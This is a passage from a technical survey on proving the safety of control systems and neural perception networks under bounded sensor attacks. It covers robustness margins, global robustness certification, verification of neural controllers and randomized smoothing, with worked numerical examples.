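B(P) = inf { Dist(s, [P] post) : pre is true in s }

If either number is positive, the system is safe.

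Robustness is the share of the safety margin that remains under attack. Forward robustness is F(Attacked)/F(P), and backward robustness is B(Attacked)/B(P). A value of 1 means the attack does not reduce the margin, and a value of 0.25 means a quarter of it is left. If the ratio is negative, the attacked system can violate its safety condition. The ratio only makes sense when the unattacked margin is positive, so a system that was already unsafe does not pass automatically, as it does under robust safety.

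In one example, a cooling system's temperature must not exceed 105 degrees. Without an attack, the temperature peaks at 101, so the forward safety is 4. An attacker who can shift the thermometer reading by 0.3 degrees raises the peak to 101.3 and reduces the forward safety to 3.7. The forward robustness is therefore 3.7/4 = 0.925. The backward robustness, however, is 1, so by that measure the attack causes no loss of safety.

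### Why the two measures disagree

A simple controller that reads the thermometer once per cycle reproduces these figures. If the reading is above 100 degrees, the controller cools until the next reading. Otherwise, the temperature can rise by up to one degree before the next reading. A true temperature of exactly 100 does not start the cooling, so the peak is 101. An attacker who subtracts 0.3 from the reading keeps the cooling off up to a true temperature of 100.3, which raises the peak to 101.3.

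If the same system starts at 104 degrees, the reading is at least 103.7 even under attack, so the cooling comes on and the temperature falls. The attack changes when the cooling begins, but with or without it, every start up to 105 degrees is safe and every start above 105 violates the limit at once. If the precondition permits starts up to 100 degrees, the backward safety is 5 in both cases, so the ratio is 1.

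Backward robustness can therefore stay at 1 until just before the system fails. In this model, an offset of 3.9 degrees raises the peak temperature to 104.9 and reduces forward robustness to 0.1/4 = 0.025, but backward robustness is still 1 because every start up to 105 is still safe. If the offset exceeds 4 degrees, the attacker can push the temperature past 105 from any start, so no start is safe.

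The backward robustness can also be the lower of the two. Suppose a second thermometer triggers an emergency shutdown, which the system needs only if it starts above 103 degrees. Runs from permitted starts peak at 101 and never need the shutdown, so an attack on this thermometer leaves the forward robustness at 1. But the attack makes some starts just above 103 dangerous, and the backward safety falls from 5 to 3, a robustness of 0.6. This loss matters to an operator who wants to know how far they could relax the precondition, for example to restart the system while it is still hot.

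### Bounding the loss with simulation distances

Computing the attacked margin directly requires analyzing everything the attacked system can do. It can be easier to show that the attacked system stays close to the unattacked one, whose margin is already known. Xiang and colleagues define two simulation distances for this purpose.

A forward simulation distance of D means that every state the attacked system can reach from a permitted start lies within D of a state that the unattacked system can reach from a permitted start. It follows that

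F(Attacked) ≥ F(P) − D.

To see why, take any state s that the attacked system reaches, and a state t at most D away that the unattacked system reaches. Every violation is at least F(P) from t, so it is at least F(P) − D from s. In the cooling example, the unattacked state nearest to 101.3 degrees is 101, which is 0.3 away, and 4 − 0.3 is exactly the attacked margin of 3.7.

A start is dangerous if the system can violate the postcondition from it. The backward simulation distance is D if every start that is dangerous under attack lies within D of one that is dangerous without the attack. The corresponding bound is B(Attacked) ≥ B(P) − D. For example, if every permitted start is at least 5 away from any start that is dangerous without the attack, and D is 1, then every permitted start is at least 4 away from any start that is dangerous under attack.

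If D is smaller than the unattacked margin, the system is safe under attack. Exact equivalence on the variables in the safety conditions is the special case where D is 0. As with robust safety, engineers could limit the proof to the effect of the attack and take the unattacked margin from flight tests.

To prove such distances, Xiang and colleagues express them as formulas in differential dynamic logic, the logic used in the earlier safety proofs, and provide proof rules designed for these formulas.

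The resulting bounds are not necessarily tight, partly because a distance counts movement in every direction, while only movement towards the unsafe states reduces the margin. If the attacker adds 0.3 to the thermometer reading, the cooling starts early and the system ends up colder, which increases the distance between the systems without reducing safety. The largest movement may also occur far from the limit, where the margin is large enough to absorb it.

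Computing the attacked margin directly avoids this looseness. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) treats the error in the controller's estimate as an input chosen by an adversary. The method starts from a function l(x) that is positive in acceptable states and zero or negative in failure states, commonly the signed distance to the failure set. For every starting state, it computes V(x), the lowest value that l reaches within a fixed time under the worst errors and outside disturbances. When l is the signed distance, the smallest V among the permitted starts is the forward margin under attack for that period. The states with V > 0 are the safe starts, so the computation also gives the backward margin.

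Finding the worst error at each state is the hard part, because a controller can respond to errors in complicated ways. Lin and colleagues solve this problem exactly for simple controllers. For others, they compute a box that contains every action the controller might take at a given state, and assume the adversary can pick any action in the box. The result is sound but can again be pessimistic, because the box may contain actions that no permitted error would produce.

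### An autonomous vehicle and a water tank

Xiang and colleagues apply these techniques to two case studies, an autonomous vehicle that must avoid a collision and a water tank. Invented numbers can show how to read such a result. Suppose a vehicle has a forward safety of 2 and a forward simulation distance of 1.5. The attack then leaves a forward margin of at least 0.5, so the forward robustness is at least 0.25. If the backward safety is √2, or about 1.41, and the backward distance is 1, the attack removes at most 71% of the backward margin. Both remaining margins are positive, so the vehicle stays safe under the attack. These figures are worst-case bounds, and the true losses may be smaller.

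A backward margin of √2 is harder to interpret than four degrees of temperature. It can arise, for instance, when the nearest dangerous start differs from a permitted one by 1 in each of two variables. If one variable were a distance in metres and the other a speed in metres per second, the margin would have no natural unit, and converting the speed to kilometres per hour would change it. Robustness figures for systems with mixed variables are therefore comparable only if the variables have the same scales.

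An imaginary water tank shows how loose a forward bound can be. The tank must never hold less than 25 kilograms of water. The inflow stops when a scale reads 40 kilograms, and a separate float switch, which the attacker can't reach, restarts it when the water drains to 30. An attacker who subtracts 3 kilograms from the scale's reading lets the tank fill to 43, so the forward simulation distance is 3. The bound therefore guarantees a forward margin of only 2 kilograms, although the actual margin is still 5 because the water never drops below 30. The backward distance is 0 because the attack doesn't make any additional starting levels dangerous.

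A defender cannot learn from either distance when the sensor most needs protection. Tini and Lanotte (2025) address this in *Formal Robustness for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Timed Attacks* with properties that relate a system's loss of safety to when the attack begins. They too use a water tank as their case study.

### An approaching car in numbers

The effect of an offset is easiest to follow in Platzer's car, which drives towards an obstacle and may accelerate only if it could still stop in time. Suppose the speed v is 20 m/s, the braking rate B is 6 m/s², the acceleration A is 2 m/s² and the control interval T is 0.1 s. These figures are illustrative and do not come from a published case study. The controller's test, or guard, is then 12d > 400 + 8 × 4.02 = 432.16, so the car may accelerate only if the obstacle is more than 36.01 metres away.

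Suppose an attacker adds 2 metres to the distance reading. At a true distance of 34.02 metres, the controller reads 36.02 and may accelerate. In the next tenth of a second the car covers 2.01 metres and reaches 20.2 m/s. It now needs 20.2²/12 = 34.00 metres to stop, but only 32.01 metres are left. Even if it brakes fully from then on, it hits the obstacle at about 4.9 m/s, or 18 km/h. The model does not include collisions, so the simulated car passes through the obstacle and stops 1.99 metres beyond it. In quantitative safety terms, the signed distance at the end of this run is −1.99.

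The repaired guard subtracts the offset bound, here 2 metres, from the reading. Every cycle then preserves the inequality 2Bd > v² again, and the original safety proof holds. The attacker's reading of 36.02 metres becomes 34.02 inside the guard, and the car brakes. Without an attack, the car has to stop accelerating at 38.01 metres instead of 36.01, which at 20 m/s is a tenth of a second earlier.

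*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) applies the same repair to a robot that moves in a plane among obstacles. The robot's measured position may differ from the true one by up to Δp, so its guard requires Δp of extra distance. A computer-checked proof in the theorem prover KeYmaera shows that the moving robot never touches an obstacle. For a stationary obstacle, the required distance is the one given by the car's braking formula, plus Δp.

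Errors in the speed reading need a different correction. In a separate proof in the same work, the measured speed can be wrong by up to Δv, and the guard uses the measured speed plus Δv throughout. For the car, a speed error of 1 m/s raises the required distance at 20 m/s from 36.01 to 39.56 metres. At 10 m/s it adds only about 1.9 metres, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. By contrast, an error in the distance reading adds the same number of metres at any speed.

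The car also shows that a designer can raise the robustness ratio by making the system more cautious, without making the sensor any harder to fool. With the original guard, the unattacked car can stop arbitrarily close to the obstacle, so its forward safety is 0 and the ratio is undefined. Suppose the guard instead subtracts c metres from the reading, and the car starts with at least c metres more than its stopping distance. The unattacked margin is then c, and an offset of up to o metres can reduce it to c − o, so the forward robustness is 1 − o/c. For o = 2, a correction of 2 metres gives a robustness of 0, although the car never hits the obstacle. Corrections of 4 and 8 metres give 0.5 and 0.75.

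### Where the offset bound comes from

These calculations all take o as given. For conventional sensors, there are established ways to find it. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* suggests taking the error intervals from a sensor's specification, such as the stated error of a GPS receiver, or from experimental measurements. If such an interval holds only with a certain probability, the safety guarantee is also probabilistic.

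A network that estimates distance from a camera image has no comparable specification. *ATOM-CBF* (2025), which deals with images unlike the network's training data, describes the error of such an estimator as an unknown function of the system's true state. Testing can measure some values of this function, but the results cover images altered by an adversary only if the test set includes them, and then only the alterations that someone tried.

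A designer could assume a very large offset. Lin and colleagues write the estimate as the true state plus a bounded error and argue that this loses no generality, because one can always choose a bound large enough to contain every error that occurs in use. They acknowledge that this makes the approach conservative. If the car had to allow for an offset of 50 metres, it could not pull away from a standstill without at least about 50 metres of clear road ahead, which would make it safe but useless in traffic. Without analysing the network, the designer also would not know whether 50 metres was enough.

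A single constant error bound can also be more conservative than necessary, because a network's error often depends on where the vehicle is. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses this dependence and reports less conservative results. Suppose the car's network overestimates distances by at most 10%, and the car uses it at up to 100 metres. A constant bound must then be 10 metres, and the car may accelerate only at readings above 46.01 metres. If the guard instead divides each reading by 1.1 to get the smallest possible true distance, the car may accelerate at readings above 39.61 metres.

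An anomaly detector may not provide the bound, because an attacker can sometimes falsify the readings by a large amount without being detected. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (Stafström, Arnström and colleagues, 2026) shows how. The system in the paper estimates its state with an observer, an algorithm that predicts the next measurement from a model and corrects its estimate by a multiple K of the difference between measurement and prediction. The detector raises an alarm if this difference exceeds a threshold ν. An attacker who knows the prediction can always report a measurement that differs from it by just under ν. The detector then raises no alarm, and the observer no longer receives any information about the true state.

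As a simple case, suppose the car is estimating its distance to an obstacle and knows its speed exactly, K is 1 per second and ν is half a metre. If an attacker always reports half a metre more than the observer predicts, the overestimate grows by half a metre every second. After four seconds it reaches 2 metres, the most the repaired guard allows, and it keeps growing. If the attacker instead had to keep each reading within half a metre of the true distance, the observer's error would settle at half a metre or less. A proof that assumes a bounded offset needs this direct limit on the error in each reading, which the detector's threshold does not provide.

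Stafström and colleagues prove that the error under such an attack can stay bounded only if the system's own dynamics are stable, meaning that deviations die out without any correction from measurements. For stable systems, they derive a bound that holds for every undetected attack and compare it with the bound for ordinary operation. If the threshold is high enough that ordinary disturbances never cause a false alarm, the bound under attack is at least as large as the ordinary one, and in practice usually larger. The designer can use the larger bound in the controller, lower the threshold and accept some false alarms, or choose a K that gives the attacker less influence but makes the observer slower to correct its estimation errors.

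Directly limiting the error of a camera-based network requires analyzing how far altered pixels can move its estimate and accounting for its error on unaltered images.

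## Two copies of a perception network: proving how far its estimates can move

Engineers who verify a car before it goes on sale do not know which images its camera will record. Their proof therefore needs global robustness, a bound δ on how much the network's estimate can differ between any two images in a domain D that lie within ε of each other.

Certifying many sample images one at a time does not give such a bound, because the output could move further on an untested image than on any tested one. In their 2021 paper on perception uncertainty, Wang and colleagues computed local bounds for a network that reads a handwritten digit and outputs a number near 0 if the digit is even and near 1 if it is odd. They let each pixel value change by up to 0.01 and tested 100 images. On average the bounds allowed the output to move by about 0.1 in either direction, but the loosest allowed a rise of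 0.29.

That paper also posed the problem of this section, which it called "design-time safety assurance": given a whole space of observations and a limit on how far an attack can alter them, does the system stay safe forever? The paper noted that an answer requires a global robustness bound, which the methods of the time could compute only for small, simple networks. It instead solved the easier problem of bounding the estimate around the current image during operation and checking safety for a limited number of steps. Its method assumes a clean error of zero, and the paper tested the network analysis and control analysis only separately. A year later, the twin-network paper by Wang and colleagues supplied a global bound and used it in an argument about a complete simulated car.

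### Bounding differences instead of ranges

A network with one input shows why the method matters. Let

f(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 1), with x between 0 and 2.

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. If an adversary can change x by at most ε = 0.1, the output changes by at most 0.1. One can read this bound off a graph, but a network with thousands of inputs has no such graph, so a verifier has to calculate the bound.

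Suppose two copies of the network receive inputs x and x′. In the first copy, the two hidden neurons are h₁ = relu(x) and h₂ = relu(x − 1). The crudest calculation bounds each copy separately. Since h₁ lies in [0, 2] and h₂ in [0, 1], the output lies in [−1, 2]. The other copy's output lies in the same range, so this calculation bounds their difference by 3. The bound doesn't depend on how close x and x′ are, so it would still be 3 if ε were a millionth.

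The remedy is to bound the difference between the copies at every neuron. The input difference is Δx = x′ − x, and the differences at the hidden neurons are Δh₁ and Δh₂. A ReLU never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign, so Δh₁ and Δh₂ both lie in [−0.1, 0.1], and the output difference Δh₁ − Δh₂ lies in [−0.2, 0.2]. This reduces the bound from 3 to 0.2, which is still twice the true value. The remaining gap arises because interval arithmetic allows h₁ to rise by 0.1 while h₂ falls by 0.1, even though both neurons depend on the same input.

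Linear relaxation removes this last error. Suppose the difference Δz at a ReLU's input lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The 2022 twin-network paper encloses the output difference Δh between two lines:

l(u − Δz)/(u − l) ≤ Δh ≤ u(Δz − l)/(u − l).

For both neurons in the example, Δz = Δx, l = −0.1 and u = 0.1, so both differences lie between 0.5Δx − 0.05 and 0.5Δx + 0.05. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the Δx terms and bounds the output difference to [−0.1, 0.1], which is its exact range.

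Relaxation rarely gives the exact answer in larger networks. The network from the first section has h₁ = relu(a + 0.5b), h₂ = relu(−0.5a + b) and output relu(h₁ − h₂). If a and b can start anywhere between −1 and 1, rather than only at 0, the exact bound for a perturbation of 0.1 rises from 0.125 to 0.2. For example, moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4) raises the output from 0.5 to 0.7. Wang and colleagues found that relaxing the two copies separately gives a bound of 2.85, while relaxing the differences between corresponding neurons gives 0.275.

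### The twin-network encoding

The exact problem is to maximise |κ(y′) − κ(y)| over all pairs of images y and y′ in D with ‖y′ − y‖∞ ≤ ε. It can take the form of a mixed-integer linear program, in which every constraint is linear but some variables must be whole numbers. The whole numbers are there for the ReLUs. If a ReLU's input z lies between L and U, with L negative and U positive, a variable s that is either 0 or 1 describes its output h exactly:

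h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ Us, h ≤ z − L(1 − s).

With s = 1 these constraints force h = z, and with s = 0 they force h = 0. Each undecided ReLU in each copy adds one such switch, which doubles the number of combinations. Solvers can rule out most combinations without trying them, but too many remain. On networks that predict a car's fuel consumption, the exact program took 74 seconds with 32 hidden neurons and produced no answer within 24 hours with 64. Reluplex, an older exact solver, took eight hours with only 16.

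Earlier work had linked the two copies only at the input and the output. The 2022 encoding interleaves them: for every hidden neuron it adds the differences Δz and Δh, tied together by

Δh = relu(z + Δz) − relu(z).

The extra variables do not change the program's exact answer, but they become useful when the program is simplified, which the paper does in two ways.

Decomposition works through the network a few layers at a time. From the ranges of the neurons and their differences at one layer, the algorithm computes the ranges two or three layers further on, then repeats the process from there. Without the difference variables, each restart would lose the fact that the copies are close together. Relaxation replaces the exact ReLU constraints with linear bounds, both for the neurons of one copy and for the differences between the copies. Relaxing every constraint leaves a linear program, which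 solvers handle quickly. Because this can make the final bound too loose, the algorithm keeps the exact constraints for the neurons whose linear bounds are furthest apart, for example 30 in each layer. The resulting δ may be larger than necessary but is never too small.

On a four-core processor, the relaxed method took 5 seconds for the network with 32 hidden neurons and gave a bound 40% above the exact one. It took between 3.3 and 4.8 hours for three digit classifiers with 1,416 to 5,824 hidden neurons at ε = 2/255. These classifiers have no exact value available, so Wang and colleagues compared each bound with the largest change that an attack could produce on any image in the dataset. For one output of the largest network, the attack produced a change of 0.519 and the certified bound was 1.521, so the true maximum lies between the two.

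### A car that follows another by camera

The closed-loop case study is the car-following simulation from the first section. Besides keeping the gap d within its limits, the car has to keep its own speed v between 0.1 and 0.7, while the car in front varies its speed between 0.2 and 0.6. The network that estimates the gap has three convolutional and two fully connected layers, and Wang and colleagues trained it on 100,000 images. Every tenth of a second, the controller sets the acceleration to

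0.3617 × (d̂ − 1.2) − 0.8582 × (v − 0.4),

where d̂ is the estimated gap.

The safety argument depends on finding an invariant set, a set of safe states that the car cannot leave in one step under any permitted error. If the car starts inside such a set, it remains safe forever, which is the infinite-time guarantee called for in the 2021 paper. The computation produced such a set for errors of up to 0.14 in the estimated gap.

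A hand calculation shows that this limit is plausible. Suppose the car in front drives steadily at 0.2 and the network always overestimates the gap by 0.14. The following car settles at a gap of about 0.59, where its acceleration is zero and the speeds are equal. With a correct estimate it would settle at 0.73. The gap must not fall below 0.5, so this leaves a margin of only 0.09 for when the car in front changes speed.

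The certified δ for ε = 2/255 and the largest clean error in the dataset add up to 0.1298, which is within the limit. In more than 1,000 minutes of simulation, an attack that shifted pixel values by up to 2/255 never raised the error above 0.14 or put the car in an unsafe state. This agrees with the proof but adds little to it, since the attack was simple, computing each perturbation in a single step. The paper gives no run time for certifying the camera network, so the hours taken to certify the digit classifiers are the nearest guide. The images are also tiny, with 1,152 pixels, while an ordinary car camera has a million or more.

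### Splitting on neuron differences

The enclosing lines introduce some error at every ReLU, and these errors compound in deep networks. Analyses of a single copy usually reduce the error by branch and bound on the sign of a neuron's input z. With two copies, one can also split on the sign of the difference Δz, that is, on which copy has the larger input at that neuron.

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use a running example that also shows what such a split can gain. The network is relu(a + b) + relu(a − b), with a and b between 0 and 1. Let ε be 0.1 again. The first ReLU's input is never negative, so its output difference is exactly Δa + Δb. The second ReLU's input difference, Δa − Δb, lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and the upper line gives Δh₂ ≤ 0.1 + 0.5(Δa − Δb). The total is then at most 0.1 + 1.5Δa + 0.5Δb, which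 can reach 0.3. Now split on the sign of Δa − Δb:

- If it is positive or zero, then Δh₂ ≤ Δa − Δb, and the total is at most 2Δa ≤ 0.2.
- If it is negative or zero, then Δh₂ ≤ 0, and the total is at most Δa + Δb ≤ 0.2.

One split has brought the bound down from 0.3 to 0.2, which is exact.

*A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) already split problems in this way. Its tool, GROCET, replaces the linear programs with matrix operations that run on a graphics processor. For the digit classifier with 1,416 neurons, it cut the run time from 4.8 hours to 0.3 and tightened the bound on one output from 0.578 to 0.446. It did much worse on colour photographs of animals and vehicles. For a network with 10,816 neurons and ε = 0.001, an attack could change one output by 1.136, but after 28 hours the certified bound was still 848, too loose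 for any safety proof. Training the network to keep its certified bound small reduced the bound to 55.8, but also lowered accuracy on test images from 75.6% to 69.4%.

RaVeN, which Banerjee, Xu and Singh published in 2024, improves the bounds without splitting. According to Fukuda and colleagues, it passes the differences through the network layer by layer with the enclosing lines of 2022, and tightens the bounds on them using information about each copy. For example, if a neuron's input is certainly negative in both copies, both outputs are zero and so is their difference, whatever Δz is.

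SABRE, the tool that Fukuda and colleagues presented in August 2026, first runs RaVeN. If the bound is too loose, SABRE picks a neuron, splits on the sign of its difference between the two copies, and solves a linear program for each half. It continues until it has verified every part, found a real violation or run out of time. A poor split doubles the work and barely tightens the bound, so SABRE chooses neurons using the dual of the linear program, a companion problem whose value also bounds the output difference. The dual is a sum with separate terms for each neuron, so SABRE can quickly estimate how much each split would tighten the bound.

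The evaluation covers 817 problems on five networks. ACAS Xu is a set of inputs and properties from aircraft collision avoidance. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR small photographs, and GTSRB German traffic signs. MNIST is used with two networks, one fully connected (F) and one convolutional (C). There are three baselines besides RaVeN. ClasIS splits on the sign of individual neurons' inputs, choosing the neurons as a verifier for a single copy would. DualIS also splits individual neurons but chooses them with SABRE's dual. RandRS splits on differences chosen at random. All three start from the problems that RaVeN leaves unsolved, so their counts in the table are problems solved beyond RaVeN's.

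| Benchmark | Neurons | Problems | RaVeN | SABRE | ClasIS | DualIS | RandRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | +67 | +12 | +9 | +44 |
| MNIST-F | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | +54 | +23 | +27 | +44 |
| MNIST-C | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | +27 | +6 | +8 | +11 |
| CIFAR | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | +23 | +28 | +31 | +8 |
| GTSRB | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | +33 | +24 | +23 | +9 |
| Total | | 817 | 115 | +204 | +93 | +98 | +116 |

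RaVeN and SABRE together solved 319 problems, or 39%, within time limits of seven minutes to two hours. Splitting on differences was clearly better on four benchmarks and worse on CIFAR, though the CIFAR result depended on ε. At ε = 1/256, SABRE added 5 problems and ClasIS added 16, but at 3/256, SABRE added 8 and ClasIS added 4. Fukuda and colleagues suggest that each split on a small difference achieves little on the CIFAR network because it has so many undecided ReLUs.

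SABRE is sound but incomplete, and more computing time would not change that. Once the sign of Δz is known, Δh can still be anything between 0 and Δz, depending on z. Consider g(x) = relu(x − 1) − relu(−x), with x between −1 and 2. Its output rises with x below 0 and above 1 and is flat in between, so a change of 0.1 in x changes the output by at most 0.1. If Δx is positive, each term can rise by up to Δx, which gives a bound of 0.2. No pair of inputs 0.1 apart can make both terms rise by the full amount, because the first term rises only above 1 and the second only below 0. But the sign of Δx already fixes the signs of both neuron differences, so no further split on a difference is available and the bound stays at 0.2. Splitting on whether x − 1 is positive would lower it to 0.1. Fukuda and colleagues leave combining the two kinds of split to future work.

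The neuron counts also need to be read alongside the size of the domain. For the image networks, the domain in these problems is a small box around one seed image, with each pixel value within 12/256 of the seed's. A certificate for such a box covers every pair of images inside it, but it does not apply to a road scene that looks different from the seed. The 2022 certificates for cruise control cover a far larger domain, with a separate range for each pixel.

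Athavale and colleagues use a weaker form of global robustness for classifiers, which requires two nearby inputs to get the same label only if the network is confident about both. A classifier that can give two answers cannot satisfy the plain form, because a tiny step across the boundary between them changes the label. Their tool, TwoSafe, handles networks with up to 500 ReLUs, where the previous limit was 15. A network that outputs a distance does not have this boundary problem, because its estimate can change gradually, and the bound for the car has to be in metres.

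### From a bound on the network to a proof about the car

The car in the previous section, with its repaired guard, is safe as long as its distance reading is never more than 2 metres wrong. Suppose a camera network provides that reading, with a clean error of at most 0.5 metres, and that a permitted perturbation can move its estimate by at most 1.5 metres. (Both figures are invented.) Since 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, the car is safe under attack. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

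1. The car is safe if every distance reading is within 2 metres of the true distance.
2. For every unaltered image that the camera can record, the estimate is within 0.5 metres of the true distance.
3. For any two images in D that differ by at most ε, the estimates differ by at most 1.5 metres.
4. The adversary alters each image by at most ε, and both the original and the altered image belong to D.

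In each control cycle, the network receives y′, an altered version of the image y that the camera would have recorded at the car's actual position. Premise 2 limits the network's error on y to 0.5 metres, and premises 3 and 4 limit how far the alteration can move the estimate to 1.5 metres. The total error is therefore at most 2 metres, and the conclusion follows from premise 1. The argument holds for any number of cycles.

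The relational comparison between y and y′ covers a single cycle, whereas the proofs for the brakes and the airliner compared an attacked journey with an unattacked one. After one cycle under attack, the car is in a slightly different place from where it would have been, so its camera records a different scene. The two images can easily differ by more than ε, and the certificate would then not apply. The joining argument avoids this by starting afresh each cycle from the car's actual position.

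The first premise is a theorem about a model of the car, and parts of that model are empirical in the cruise-control study. Wang and colleagues assumed that the car knows its own speed exactly, so the theorem does not cover attacks on the speed sensor. They took the bounds on the model's inaccuracy from simulations.

The bound on the clean error is the weakest premise, because no formula describes every image a camera could capture. In the cruise-control study, a single image with a clean error above 0.0832 would invalidate the proof, and the dataset already contains one with an error of 0.0730.

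The bound on the network is a theorem, at least for ideal arithmetic, but it applies only to images within its domain. If low sun pushes some pixels outside the ranges set in the cruise-control study, the certificate does not cover the image. Wider ranges would cover more such images, but they would also admit more images that no camera will ever record, and these can make δ larger.

The guarantee also assumes that the adversary changes no pixel by more than ε. A sticker on the car in front, or a laser aimed at the lens, changes a few pixels by far more than 2/255. Raising ε to cover every possible change would make δ as large as the network's whole output range.

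Even if all four premises hold, adding the two bounds can be too pessimistic. Suppose that at long range the clean error is at most 0.5 metres and a perturbation adds at most 0.7 metres, while at short range the clean error is at most 0.1 metres and a perturbation adds at most 1.5 metres. The total error is then never more than 1.6 metres, but adding the largest value of each gives a bound of 2 metres. Bounding the total separately at long and short range would reduce this to 1.6 metres.

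The sum of δ and the clean error has to be small, so a designer cannot simply train for a small δ. A network that outputs "30 metres" for every image has δ = 0, but its clean error makes it useless. Accuracy fell when GROCET's developers trained for robustness, which is a milder case of the same conflict.

### Neural controllers in differential dynamic logic

In the cruise-control study, the proof about the car comes from numerically computing an invariant set. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) instead connects a network to a proof in the logic used earlier for the brakes and the airliner. This network is the controller, which reads the exact state, such as the distance and relative speed of the car ahead, and outputs an action.

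Their method, VerSAILLE, starts from a control envelope, a rule that lists all the actions a safe controller may take and leaves the choice between them open. Platzer's rule for when a car may brake or accelerate is an example. Someone proves the envelope safe in differential dynamic logic. An existing technique, ModelPlex, then turns it into an arithmetic formula that is true exactly when an action is permitted in a given state. Write this as permitted(d, v, a), and let inv(d, v) be the invariant from the safety proof. What remains to be shown about the network g is

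for all d and v: inv(d, v) implies permitted(d, v, g(d, v)).

This claim concerns only the network and involves no differential equations or repetition. If it is true, the network always stays within the envelope, so the envelope's safety proof also covers the network for an unlimited time.

Such formulas contain products, such as the v² in a stopping distance, but most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues built a second method, Mosaic, to handle such formulas. It divides the input space into regions, replaces the curved boundaries with straight pieces, and gives each region to an ordinary verifier. When the verifier reports a possible violation, Mosaic checks it against the original formula, so the straight pieces cause no false alarms. The method is sound and complete for ReLU networks.

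For the cruise-control example, the tool took 47 to 300 seconds to verify a network or list all its violations. The main test used eight networks, each with six layers of 45 ReLUs, that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. With the other aircraft in level flight, two of the networks were safe, apart from their "clear of conflict" advice, which the analysis left out. The other six were unsafe, and the tool mapped between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of violations for each. In one case, a network's advice switched from climbing to descending, which led to a near collision six seconds later. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies the approach to a neural controller for driving straight ahead on a motorway and uses the proven constraints to monitor the controller while it drives.

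None of this covers perception. An attack on a camera has no place in a model whose controller reads the true distance, and one cannot simply replace g with a network that reads images, because the formula would then have to state which image belongs to which distance. The offset bound offers a way round. Let the controller receive an estimate d̂ that may be anywhere within o of the true distance, and prove

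for all d, d̂ and v: inv(d, v) and |d̂ − d| ≤ o imply permitted(d, v, g(d̂, v)).

The network must now choose an action that is safe at the true distance, although it receives only the estimate. This adds one variable and a linear condition to the original formula, so Mosaic can still handle the arithmetic. The proof of the envelope would not change. The theorem that links the network to the envelope would have to allow for the uncertain input, and the controller would probably need retraining, because one that accelerates as much as the envelope permits would fail the new test.

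Together, a twin-network certificate for the camera network and a bound on its clean error would then have to show that the estimate stays within o. This division of work also suits the tools. The largest controllers that Teuber and colleagues verified have 270 ReLUs, far fewer than the image networks in the twin-network experiments, but a controller that reads two or three numbers can be small. The image network can be larger because its certificate only has to give an upper bound on how far the estimate moves. The logical proof would have to assume the clean error, because a hybrid program that models distances and speeds doesn't model the camera.

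## Vehicle control driven by certified predictions

A network that never estimates distance can still make a car unsafe. In *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023) consider a car whose network predicts tyre grip from its view of the road, and whose controller sets the speed and steering to match. They describe their method as the first to combine certified predictions with robust control, which is designed to work for every value in a given range.

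### Why an unchanged prediction is the wrong target

Most earlier certificates for classifiers gave the largest perturbation that cannot change the predicted label. Yang and colleagues object that this treats all errors as equally bad. If the network classifies a sunny road as rainy, the car drives more slowly than it needs to, but if it classifies a snowy road as sunny, the car may enter a bend too fast. Requiring that the label never change counts both as failures, so it is often stricter than safety demands. For numerical predictions, the danger is that a requirement is too lenient, since an error that looks small can cause an accident.

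Their remedy gives each label a safe set of labels that can replace it without making the car less cautious. The safe set for "heavy rain" contains heavy rain and snow, and the set for "light rain" contains those two and light rain. The set for "snow" contains only snow, so the prediction for a snowy image still must not change. For a sunny image, every label is safe, so no perturbation can violate the requirement.

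The paper does not fully apply its own argument. The controller uses only a range of grip values to represent the road, and the study gives asphalt and cobblestone the same range. Mistaking cobblestone for asphalt would therefore not change how the car drives, yet the safe set of "cobblestone" excludes asphalt.

### Certifying a label by adding noise

The certificates come from randomized smoothing, which runs the network on many copies of the image, each with random noise added to every pixel, and returns the most frequent label. A perturbation that is small compared with the noise hardly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can hardly change how often the network returns each label.

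Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, P_a the winning label's share of the vote, and P_b the largest share of any label outside the winner's safe set. For every altered image y′ with ‖y′ − y‖₂ ≤ τ, the smoothed label stays in the safe set, where

τ = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(P_a) − Φ⁻¹(P_b)).

The 2-norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the vote is 55% heavy rain, 40% snow, 4% light rain and 1% sunny. If the label must stay heavy rain, the competing label is snow and the radius τ is 0.09. If snow is also acceptable, the competing label is light rain and the radius is 0.47, five times as large.

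Unlike the bounds from linear relaxation, this guarantee is probabilistic, because the certifier cannot compute the vote shares exactly and must estimate them from samples. As *Position* (2025) explains, the usual certificate replaces P_a with a lower confidence bound and P_b with an upper one. If each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong and a car needs ten per second, the car could receive a wrong one every 100 seconds on average.

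Randomized smoothing doesn't analyse the network's layers, so it works for networks of any size, but it takes a lot of computing time. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that it usually needs tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input. At 100,000 samples per image, a car processing ten images a second would have to run its network a million times a second. The paper's method cuts the number of samples by a factor of 100 to 1,000 for large models that process images and text.

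### Certifying a number

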